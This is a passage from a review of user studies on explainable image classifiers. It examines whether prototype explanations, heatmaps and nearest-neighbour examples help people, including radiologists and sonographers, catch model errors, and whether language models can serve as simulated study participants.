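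In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated their confidence that it was right. In another, they saw four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with an explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct. In ProtoTree's version of the second task, participants judged whether each of the last two prototypes in the decision tree was present in the photograph, and their two answers led to one of four species.

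| Method | Correct predictions judged correct | Wrong predictions judged correct | Difference, in points | Correct prediction picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 | 33.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 | 45.6% |

With every method, participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. When choosing the correct prediction from four options, they did better than the 25% expected by chance, but only slightly better with ProtoTree (33.8%). If the two ProtoTree judgements were independent and equally difficult, participants would have got each one right about 58% of the time. The tree itself didn't seem to confuse them, since they correctly answered 86.5% of questions about a simple practice tree.

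The last column covers only photographs that the network classified correctly. For the heatmaps, Kim and colleagues repeated the task with misclassified photographs, and accuracy with Grad-CAM fell from 71.2% to 26.4%, close to chance. They didn't do this for the prototype networks, so the 54.5% doesn't show how well ProtoPNet's explanations would help someone find the right species when the network is wrong.

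### Do these results show over-trust?

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations are likely to make people trust a model even when it is wrong. Testing that claim would require comparing people who saw explanations with people who didn't. They left out this comparison because, with the species names hidden, a prediction without an explanation would have given participants no information. Participants may instead have accepted wrong predictions because they expect computers to be right, or because people tend to agree when they are unsure. Randomly chosen prototypes could have served as a control. If participants had believed wrong predictions just as often with random prototypes, the content of the explanations couldn't have been what persuaded them.

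Participants accepted 53.6% of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions, which is also hard to distinguish from guessing at 50% (p ≈ 0.48). Their rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35.9 points, so the average over 50 people has a standard error of about 5 points. ProtoTree's 62.8% is harder to explain by chance (p ≈ 0.01).

How often participants believed wrong predictions is also hard to interpret without knowing how often they believed correct ones. A participant who accepted every prediction would seem to trust the explanations too much, but might have ignored them. With ProtoPNet, participants accepted correct predictions 19.6 percentage points more often than wrong ones, the largest difference of the four methods, so its explanations gave some warning of errors. With ProtoTree, the difference was only 3.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

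Grad-CAM's heatmaps led people to accept more wrong predictions than either prototype network did. The comparison is rough because the four methods explained different networks, which made different mistakes. Still, these results give no reason to think that prototypes mislead people more than heatmaps do.

The displays also differed from what a real user would see. After pilot studies, Kim and colleagues removed most of the technical detail from ProtoPNet's explanations and kept the matched patches. Davoodi and colleagues object that hiding the scores and sorting the prototypes by class departs from how the network decides. Participants might have been more doubtful if they had seen that the predicted species was only narrowly ahead of another. But they had to rate the similarity of every match, which may have made them look more carefully than most users would.

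Most participants knew little about machine learning, and they weren't chosen for their knowledge of birds. An expert who could see the species name might reject a wrong prediction immediately, whatever the explanation showed. But she might also be better at thinking of reasons why two patches match. Kim and colleagues say a better test would use the people who would work with the system.

### Do people see the resemblance?

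A prototype explanation should persuade people only if they agree that the part of the image looks like the prototype. Kim and colleagues compared participants' similarity ratings with the networks' scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation was 0.06, so the two were practically unrelated. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 for the four-way task (p = 0.49) and −0.52 for the single predictions (p = 0.12). Since neither is significant, they concluded that ProtoPNet's similarity scores also differ from people's judgements.

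The evidence for ProtoPNet is weaker than this suggests. The researchers were looking for a negative correlation, probably because they compared the ratings with each prototype's rank, where 1 is the strongest match. If so, both results lean towards agreement between people and the network. The p-values are also consistent with a calculation from only ten data points, where even a fairly strong relationship can miss significance.

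Davoodi and colleagues asked simpler questions about more networks. They trained six part-prototype networks on images of birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and their wild relatives, then recruited people online to judge the results. Participants compared two prototypes at a time and chose the one whose highlighted patch was better, or answered "both" or "none". A good patch had to contain only relevant, identifying parts of the animal or car. In a separate task, participants saw two pairs, each showing a prototype and its match in a new photograph, and chose the pair or pairs whose marked regions were conceptually similar.

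| Network | Prototypes accepted | Matches accepted | Network's decision guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

People accepted most of the prototypes but fewer than half of the matches, even though the researchers had chosen the prototypes that mattered most to each decision. The problem is clearest in ProtoTree, where nearly nine in ten prototypes looked sensible but only about a third of the matches did. Someone who checked only a ProtoTree's prototypes would think much better of it than someone who also checked the matches.

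These percentages may be somewhat too low, because a participant who thought both pairs were acceptable but preferred one might have picked only that one. The results also combine three image collections, so they don't describe birds alone.

When Davoodi and colleagues reduced TesNet to a single prototype for each of the seven animal classes, it was still about 88% accurate, but the prototypes bore little resemblance to the regions they matched. Matches can be this poor because the network classifies a fox correctly as long as the photograph is closer to the fox prototype than to the other six, even if the photograph and the prototype don't look much alike.

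### Can people predict what the model will do?

Participants correctly guessed ProtoPNet's decision 96% of the time, which makes the last column of that table the most encouraging. Each explanation listed the ten most active prototypes with their matches in the photograph. For each prototype, it also gave a class number instead of the species or car name, and a confidence level relative to the top match. Participants were told in the instructions that the model would choose based on how similar the prototypes were and how often each class appeared.

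With that information, a participant could succeed by finding the class number that appeared most often near the top of the list, and the task would be almost as easy without the pictures. The 96% therefore shows that people can follow ProtoPNet's final sum, but not that the pictures helped them. In the ProtoConcepts study, which hid the probabilities, people with ProtoPNet's explanations did no better than chance. ProtoPool's low score fits this account, because its display gave three class numbers for each prototype, which made them much harder to count.

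Davoodi and colleagues also used only photographs for which the network reached the same decision using just its top ten prototypes. Most of ProtoPNet's decisions on birds passed this test, but only 12% of ProtoPool's did. So the results don't show how well people would predict decisions that depend on more than ten prototypes. Soria and colleagues' explanations were much longer because they had to guarantee the decision.

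A fairer test of the pictures would ask people to predict something they can't read off a list of labels. *DisParQ* (2026) does this with 120 participants. They see pictures of one visual concept the model has learned, then a new photograph with four marked regions, and choose the region where they think the model will detect the concept, or "none of the above". The right answer is the region where the model detects the concept, whether or not that seems sensible to a person.

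Several studies test separately whether people believe a model's prediction and whether they can guess what it predicted. In *InfoDisent* (2024), one group judged whether the model's predictions were right. Another group saw explanations for the two most likely classes and guessed which one the model had chosen. Each group had 60 people for each image collection. The second group did better than chance with photographs of both birds and everyday objects. This is evidence that the explanations convey something about the model's choice, although, as in LucidPPN's guessing test, people could have guessed correctly just by recognising the subject of the photograph.

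### When approval stands in for trust

Surveys of whether people like an explanation are easier to run, and researchers sometimes draw conclusions about trust from them. Galus, Farganus and colleagues (2026) built *XSPLAIN*, a prototype method for classifying three-dimensional objects, and asked 51 people to compare its explanations with two kinds of heatmap. Participants chose XSPLAIN's explanations as the best of the three 48.4% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. They also rated how confident each explanation made them in the model's prediction, and XSPLAIN had the largest share of the highest ratings. Galus and colleagues say this shows that it "provides transparency and user trust". But higher confidence is an improvement only if it falls when the prediction is wrong, and the reported results don't separate right predictions from wrong ones.

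Medical studies often measure approval too. In *ProtoSSL* (2026), participants judged whether prototypes taken from recordings of the heart's electrical activity were good examples of the predicted diagnosis and whether their matches were convincing. The questions were adapted from Davoodi and colleagues. The answers measure how plausible the explanations seemed to participants, not how faithful they were to the model's reasoning.

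People can also give faithful explanations low ratings. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), one radiologist rated ProtoPNet's explanations of masses in breast scans. She found 89% of the explanations convincing when the network predicted a malignant mass, but only 50% when it predicted a benign one. She was meant to give low scores to explanations that highlighted irrelevant regions or missed regions she would have examined. An explanation that faithfully showed the network relying on a shortcut would therefore get a low score.

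People's sense of their own understanding is no more reliable. After completing their task, participants in *HIVE* rated their understanding of the explanation method at 3.8 out of 5 on average, but this fell to 3.5 once they learned how well they had done. They still valued the explanations. They said they would choose a model without them only if it were 6.2% more accurate for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk use such as driving.

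*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* describes interviews by Naiseh and colleagues with 16 physicians and pharmacists who prescribe cancer drugs. The clinicians generally liked the five kinds of explanation they saw, which included examples, but they were also sceptical and showed a lack of trust.

### Radiologists and lung nodules

*GRAPE* (2026), which proposes a prototype network for chest X-rays, warns that convincing explanations may be unfaithful and that clinicians could rely on them too much. Few studies have tested whether this happens. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies and found that 63 used some kind of explanation. Only four reported evidence from users that explanations improved clinicians' decisions or helped them trust the model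 to the right degree.

*Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024) included the comparison that HIVE lacked. Its model, Proto-Caps, predicts whether a nodule in a lung scan is malignant. The model first represents visual attributes that radiologists use, such as how round the nodule is and how sharp its edge is. It then finds the closest stored prototype for each attribute and combines the vectors of those prototypes to make its prediction. The prediction therefore depends on the prototypes, as it does in ProtoPNet.

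Six radiologists at a German university hospital judged 36 nodules. For 12 nodules, they saw only the model's prediction. For another 12, they also saw its attribute scores, and for the last 12, they also saw both the scores and a prototype image for each attribute. Half of the predictions in each group of 12 were wrong, although the model is normally about 93% accurate.

When the model was right, the radiologists' diagnoses were more accurate with more explanation. When it was wrong, the attribute scores made little difference, but diagnoses were less accurate when the radiologists also saw the prototypes. Their confidence in wrong predictions also tended to rise with more explanation, while their confidence in correct predictions hardly changed.

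Over-trust would produce this pattern, but the statistical evidence is weak. At each level, the figures for wrong predictions come from 36 judgements (six radiologists each assessing six nodules), and Gallée and colleagues report no significance tests. Each level used different nodules, so those shown with prototypes may have been harder to diagnose. Prototypes never appeared without attribute scores, so the effect of prototypes alone is unknown.

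The radiologists also had less information than usual, because they saw only a single flat slice of each scan and no patient history. Gallée and colleagues suggest that the resulting uncertainty may have made them easier to influence.

Five of the six participants said that the attribute scores helped them judge malignancy. Three said the same of the prototypes, even though participants were least accurate with prototypes when diagnosing nodules that the model got wrong. They described the explanations as a second opinion and a reminder of which features to check. Such a reminder could help when the model's prediction is correct, but it could also draw attention to features that seem to support a wrong prediction.

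### Sonographers and gestational age

A more recent study, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), found no clear increase in over-trust. Nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. They judged 65 images in each of three stages, first alone, then with a part-prototype network's estimates, and finally with its estimates and explanations.

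| Measure (average of ten clinicians) | Alone | With estimates | With estimates and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Confidence in their own estimate, out of 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Weight of advice | none given | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | none possible | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm", out of 5 | not asked | 3.30 | 3.00 |

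The weight of advice measures how far the clinicians moved towards the model:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

If a clinician first guessed 200 days, the model estimated 220 and the clinician then settled on 213, the weight would be 13 / 20, or 0.65. Appropriate reliance is the share of cases in which clinicians relied on the model when its estimate was better than their own, or didn't when it was worse. Over-reliance means relying on the model when its estimate was worse.

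Seeing the model's estimates reduced the clinicians' errors considerably. Adding explanations made the clinicians slightly more confident (p = 0.014) but had no significant effect on their errors, their reliance on the model or their trust in it. If anything, trust fell, with agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rising from 2.50 to 3.10 (p = 0.084). Some clinicians said the explanations were confusing or didn't match how they would judge an image.

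In the last stage, the sonographers under-relied on the model, ignoring it when it was better, about twice as often as they over-relied on it. This doesn't contradict the radiologists' results, because the sonographers had few opportunities to over-rely, whereas half of the radiologists' cases had a wrong prediction. The model's average error was 9.4 days, against 23.5 for the sonographers working alone. Sonographers don't normally estimate age by eye, so their own estimates were seldom better than the model's.

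With ten participants, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. The researchers compared errors and reliance across stages using tests designed for separate groups of people, which are usually less sensitive than tests that compare each person's results between stages. Explanations always came last, so practice may account for some of the extra confidence.

Participants also varied widely around these averages. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Those who said the explanations had helped tended to make smaller errors with them than without them (r = −0.74 between their ratings and the change in error). But age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit.

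## When do examples help people catch a model's errors?

Training examples can help people reject a model's wrong predictions, but they can also make those predictions more convincing. Most of the evidence comes from studies in which people see a classifier's prediction alongside similar training images and decide whether to accept the prediction.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 studies of how people use AI advice and warn that people can score well just by accepting an accurate system's advice. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who accepts every prediction is also right 90% of the time, without catching any errors. As with HIVE, the results for right and wrong predictions therefore need to be read separately.

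### Everyday objects and dog breeds

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) compared nearest neighbours with heatmaps in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. They recruited 320 people online. About half judged photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday objects and animals, and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. Each participant saw a photograph with the classifier's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was right. One group saw nothing else. Another also saw the three training images of the predicted class closest to the photograph in the classifier's latent space. The other three groups saw heatmaps, and one group's heatmaps marked the most prominent object in the photograph without using the classifier. The table gives results for four of the five groups.

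| Shown with the label and confidence | Objects, right labels accepted | Objects, wrong labels rejected | Dogs, right labels accepted | Dogs, wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Heatmap made without the classifier | 83.8% | 60.4% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

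With everyday objects, people who saw neighbours did best on both measures. In one case, the classifier had mistaken a bee-eater for a lorikeet, and even the closest lorikeets in the training data had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. But the gain in rejected errors was only 2.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4 points even if every judgement is independent. The gain also came almost entirely from errors made with less than 30% confidence, where rejections rose from 78.6% to 88.6%. For errors made with at least 80% confidence, rejections rose only from 43.2% to 44.8%.

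For dog photographs, seeing nearest neighbours made people worse at catching errors. The classifier usually confused a breed with a similar one, and the closest training images of the wrong breed looked much like the dog in the photograph. Participants accepted two-thirds of the wrong labels. They rejected the most wrong labels when shown the heatmap made without the classifier, but they also rejected more correct ones, so this heatmap probably made them more suspicious in general.

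An average would have hidden this, because participants who saw neighbours had the highest accuracy (82.9%) when Nguyen and colleagues weighted the dog results by how often each kind of photograph occurs in the collection. The classifier labels most dog photographs correctly and with high confidence, and participants with neighbours accepted 97.5% of those labels, compared with 86.7% for participants who saw only the label and confidence.

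Before each question, every participant in the study saw three random training images that the classifier had correctly and confidently assigned to the predicted class. Because nobody judged a label without examples, the results show the effect of adding close neighbours to clear examples of the class.

In a smaller test, 11 machine learning researchers also made more correct decisions with neighbours (76.7%) than with Grad-CAM heatmaps (68.0%). Some of the photographs contained noise designed to fool the classifier, so its labels for them were all wrong. The researchers rejected 47 of 64 of these labels (73%) with neighbours and 32 of 46 (70%) with heatmaps. This difference is too small to show that neighbours helped them catch more errors.

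### Neighbours that take part in the decision

Whereas the three neighbours in that study played no part in the classifier's prediction, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, tested neighbours that helped determine it. One of their bird classifiers finds the 20 training images closest to a photograph and predicts the most common species among them. It shows users up to five of those images, all from the predicted species.

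Another classifier starts with the 50 closest training images and reranks them by comparing parts. It matches patches of the photograph with patches of each training image, keeps the five best pairs, and predicts the species by a vote among the 20 images with the best matches. The display shows five images from the predicted species, with boxes around the matched patches. Another group saw this kind of display without the boxes.

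About 60 people used each display, and half of the predictions they judged were wrong. Because of that even split, the two rates follow from the overall accuracy and the share of predictions that people accepted:

right predictions accepted = overall accuracy + acceptance rate − 50%

With plain neighbours, for instance, people made 64.75% correct decisions and accepted 81.53% of all predictions, so they accepted 96.3% of the right ones.

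| Shown with the predicted species and confidence | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No neighbours | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% |
| Plain neighbours | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% |
| Neighbours ranked by matching parts, boxes hidden | 92.7% | 38.8% | 65.7% |
| Neighbours ranked by matching parts, with boxes | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% |

Plain neighbours hardly changed overall accuracy, but people caught fewer errors with them than with no neighbours. The boxes made the largest difference. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the boxes helped because some showed the classifier matching background or other uninformative patches, which gave people a reason to doubt it. This fits the results better than their other suggestion, that ranking by parts helped by producing more varied images. With the boxes hidden, people still caught slightly fewer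 errors than those who saw no neighbours.

That doubt also leads people to reject more correct predictions. If a classifier is right 85% of the time, close to the accuracy of these classifiers on birds, then for every 100 predictions, people using the boxes would miss about 7 errors and reject 12 correct predictions. People using plain neighbours would miss 10 errors but reject only 3 correct predictions. The boxes are therefore worth using only if missing an error is at least about three times as bad as rejecting a correct prediction.

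### Why examples from competing classes might help

Both studies showed participants only neighbours from the predicted class. Such neighbours can make almost any plausible label look right, because a large class often contains something that resembles the input. A close match is strong evidence for a species only if a bird of another species would be unlikely to have such a match.

Suppose 95% of Caspian terns closely resemble a Caspian tern in the training data, but so do 80% of elegant terns, a similar species. If a bird is equally likely to be either, seeing such a match raises the probability that it is a Caspian tern from 50% to only 95 / (95 + 80), or 54%. For a lorikeet and a bee-eater, the figures might be 95% and 5%, and a matching lorikeet would raise the probability of a lorikeet to 95%. This would explain why neighbours from the predicted class seemed to help with objects but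 not with dogs.

The remedy is to show the closest match from each competing class. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 60 people judging a classifier's predictions on bird photographs. One display showed the five closest matches from the predicted species, and the other showed the closest match from each of the five species the classifier ranked most likely. People correctly judged whether a prediction was right 54.55% of the time with the first display, little better than chance, and 64.58% with the second. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the improvement to less over-reliance on the classifier.

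However, they overstate the problem with the older kind of display. They write that people in the 2022 study accepted 81.5% of wrong bird predictions, but that figure covers all predictions, right and wrong. The rate for wrong predictions was 66.8%.

Similar evidence exists outside images. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes a study by Valerie Chen, Vera Liao and colleagues (2023) on whether explanations help people judge when to rely on a model. Participants predicted a person's income bracket from census data or a person's profession from a short biography. Some saw which features had influenced the model, and others saw similar training cases. Only the training cases improved overall performance. In Kenny and colleagues' reconstruction of the display, each case has its true label, which may differ from the model's prediction. If the model predicts a high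 income but the two most similar people both have low incomes, users can see evidence against the prediction. The overall improvement could have come from accepting more right predictions, rejecting more wrong ones, or both.

### Typical examples instead of close ones

One study helped people catch errors with examples from the predicted class alone, so examples from competing classes can't be the whole explanation. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, asked 98 people to check a classifier of handwritten digits in Kannada, a south Indian script they didn't know. Half of the 36 predictions were wrong. Everyone saw three training images of the predicted digit, which were typical examples for one group and nearest neighbours for the other, chosen by the twin-system method that compares contributions to the class score.

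To find typical examples, the program first identifies regions of the image that matter to the model's predictions for each digit. It then builds an average-looking version of the digit by taking the median value of each pixel across all its training images. Finally, it picks the three training images with the lowest value of

L = Σ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²

where N is a training image, P is the median image, and each Mᵢ is a mask that blanks out everything except one of the important regions. A low value means that the image looks like a standard specimen of the digit in the places that matter.

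Participants rated how correct each prediction was on a five-point scale. For wrong predictions, the average was 2.49 with typical examples and 2.83 with nearest neighbours, so typical examples made people more doubtful. For right predictions, the ratings were almost the same, at 4.33 and 4.35. With typical examples, people were faster and judged 70% of predictions correctly, compared with 65% with nearest neighbours. They didn't find typical examples more helpful, and their trust in the system didn't differ significantly between the two kinds. The study had no group that saw no examples, so it can't show that either kind is better than none.

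Typical examples probably helped because the program didn't choose them to resemble the input. The nearest neighbours of a misread digit are often unusual examples of the wrong class, like the zeros that Kenny and Keane's twin system retrieved for a misread 6. Such neighbours make the mistake look reasonable, whereas three standard zeros would make the 6 look out of place. The same method might work less well on birds, because a correctly identified juvenile could look wrong beside three typical adults.

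These results suggest more broadly that examples help people catch errors when the display for a wrong prediction looks different from the display for a right one. Rival species, standard specimens and boxes on irrelevant patches can create that difference. Searching the predicted class for the closest match tends to remove it, especially when the classes look alike.

One result is hard to explain even with this rule. The 2022 study also tested everyday objects, where neighbours from a wrong class should look obviously wrong. By the same calculation as for birds, people rejected about 71% of wrong predictions when they saw no neighbours, 56% with plain neighbours and 60–64% with matched parts. This contradicts the 2021 study, in which neighbours seemed to help slightly. The 2021 comparison is fairer because everyone judged the same classifier's predictions. In 2022, the classifiers made different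 mistakes, and the ordinary network's may have been easier to spot. Neither study clearly shows that examples help people catch errors in everyday objects.

### Evidence about the answer or about the model?

A person could catch many of these errors with a field guide. Side-by-side pictures of a Caspian tern and an elegant tern help someone name the bird in a photograph, even though the guide contains no information about how the classifier works. Retrieved examples can help in the same way because their true labels are evidence about the answer, whether or not the model used those examples.

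A second experiment in *PCNN* shows how much evidence of this kind a model can leave unused. Nguyen and colleagues trained a separate network, the comparator, to estimate whether two photographs show the same species. For each of the ten species the original classifier rates most likely, their program finds the training image closest to the input photograph and multiplies the comparator's score for that pair by the classifier's probability for the species. If the classifier gave Caspian tern 0.5 and elegant tern 0.3, and the comparator scored their closest images at 0.2 and 0.9, the products would be 0.10 and 0.27, and the prediction would change to elegant tern.

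This raised accuracy on birds from 85.83% to 88.59% for the best classifier, and from 62.81% to 74.59% for a weaker one. The original classifiers didn't change. The comparison with the neighbours added information that the classifiers' predictions hadn't reflected, so the neighbours could improve a decision without describing how the classifier had made it.

Ford and Keane's typical examples are even less specific to the decision. The formula for choosing them has no term for the input, so if the program searches the whole class, it will pick the same three examples for every image that gets the same label. The important regions depend on the model, but the examples can't show what was different about a particular prediction.

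Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighting system improved decisions without being faithful. The plain neighbours in the bird study show that the reverse can also happen. These neighbours voted for the predicted species, so displaying them was faithful to part of the decision, yet people caught fewer errors with the display than without it. Worse decisions therefore don't show that an explanation is unfaithful.

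Adding examples can still make an explanation more faithful while helping users catch errors. The nearest-neighbour classifier's display left out every vote for another species. If 11 of the 20 neighbours were Caspian terns and nine were elegant terns, it would show five Caspian terns and a confidence of 55%. Adding some of the elegant terns would give a fuller account of the vote and show the user a rival species. An ordinary network doesn't take such a vote, so adding rival examples would help users judge its answer without making the explanation more faithful.

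The difference between spotting an error and knowing its cause matters most to someone who wants to repair the model. A birdwatcher only needs to know that the bird isn't a Caspian tern. An engineer also needs to know whether the classifier relied on the beak, the background or file compression, and he can't learn that just by correctly rejecting its answer.

### Language models as simulated participants

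Studies with people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat. Kenny and colleagues propose using multimodal language models, which can take images as well as text, as simulated participants. They ask only whether the models rank different explanations in the same order as people do, and don't expect the scores to match.

Let μ be the average human score with an explanation, and ε the amount by which the language model's score differs from it. The model ranks explanations i and j in the human order whenever

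|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|

Suppose people score 70% with one explanation and 65% with another. If a language model scores 15 points higher than people with the first and 18 points higher with the second, it gets 85% and 83%, so the first explanation still ranks higher. If it scores only 10 points higher with the first, it gets 80% and 83%, so the second ranks higher.

Kenny and colleagues adapted five published studies for 14 language models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemma and Qwen. The models' results had an average rank correlation of 0.65 with the human results, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The most relevant test is the census task from Chen, Liao and colleagues' study. People did best on it with similar cases, next best with no help, and worst with feature scores.

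All 14 language models' orders correlated positively with the human order, but with only three conditions, half of all possible orders do. Four models reproduced the human order exactly, one had a tie, and the other nine swapped two neighbouring conditions (a correlation of 0.5). A researcher relying on a model that swapped the top two would conclude that examples are worse than no help. The simulated participants with no explanation also didn't see the classifier's prediction, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the examples from that of the prediction.

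The tests give little reason to trust simulated participants in studies of prototype explanations. None of the five involved judging whether two pictures look alike, the judgement that misled people about dogs and birds. Language models may also know too much to stand in for beginners. On the biography task, they did so well without help that explanations had little room to improve their scores, and a model that recognises an elegant tern could reject "Caspian tern" without looking at the examples.

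Across 26 comparisons, Kenny and colleagues found that more language models reproduced the human order when the human scores were further apart. On birds, people's overall accuracy with plain neighbours and with no neighbours differed by less than one point, so a ranking based on overall accuracy would be unreliable there. It also would not show the eight-point drop in the share of errors that people caught.

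Kenny and colleagues recommend using simulated participants to supplement human studies, for example to choose which explanations to test on people first. Before using them even for this with prototypes, researchers could repeat the 2022 bird study with language models as the participants and check whether plain neighbours also make them accept more wrong predictions.
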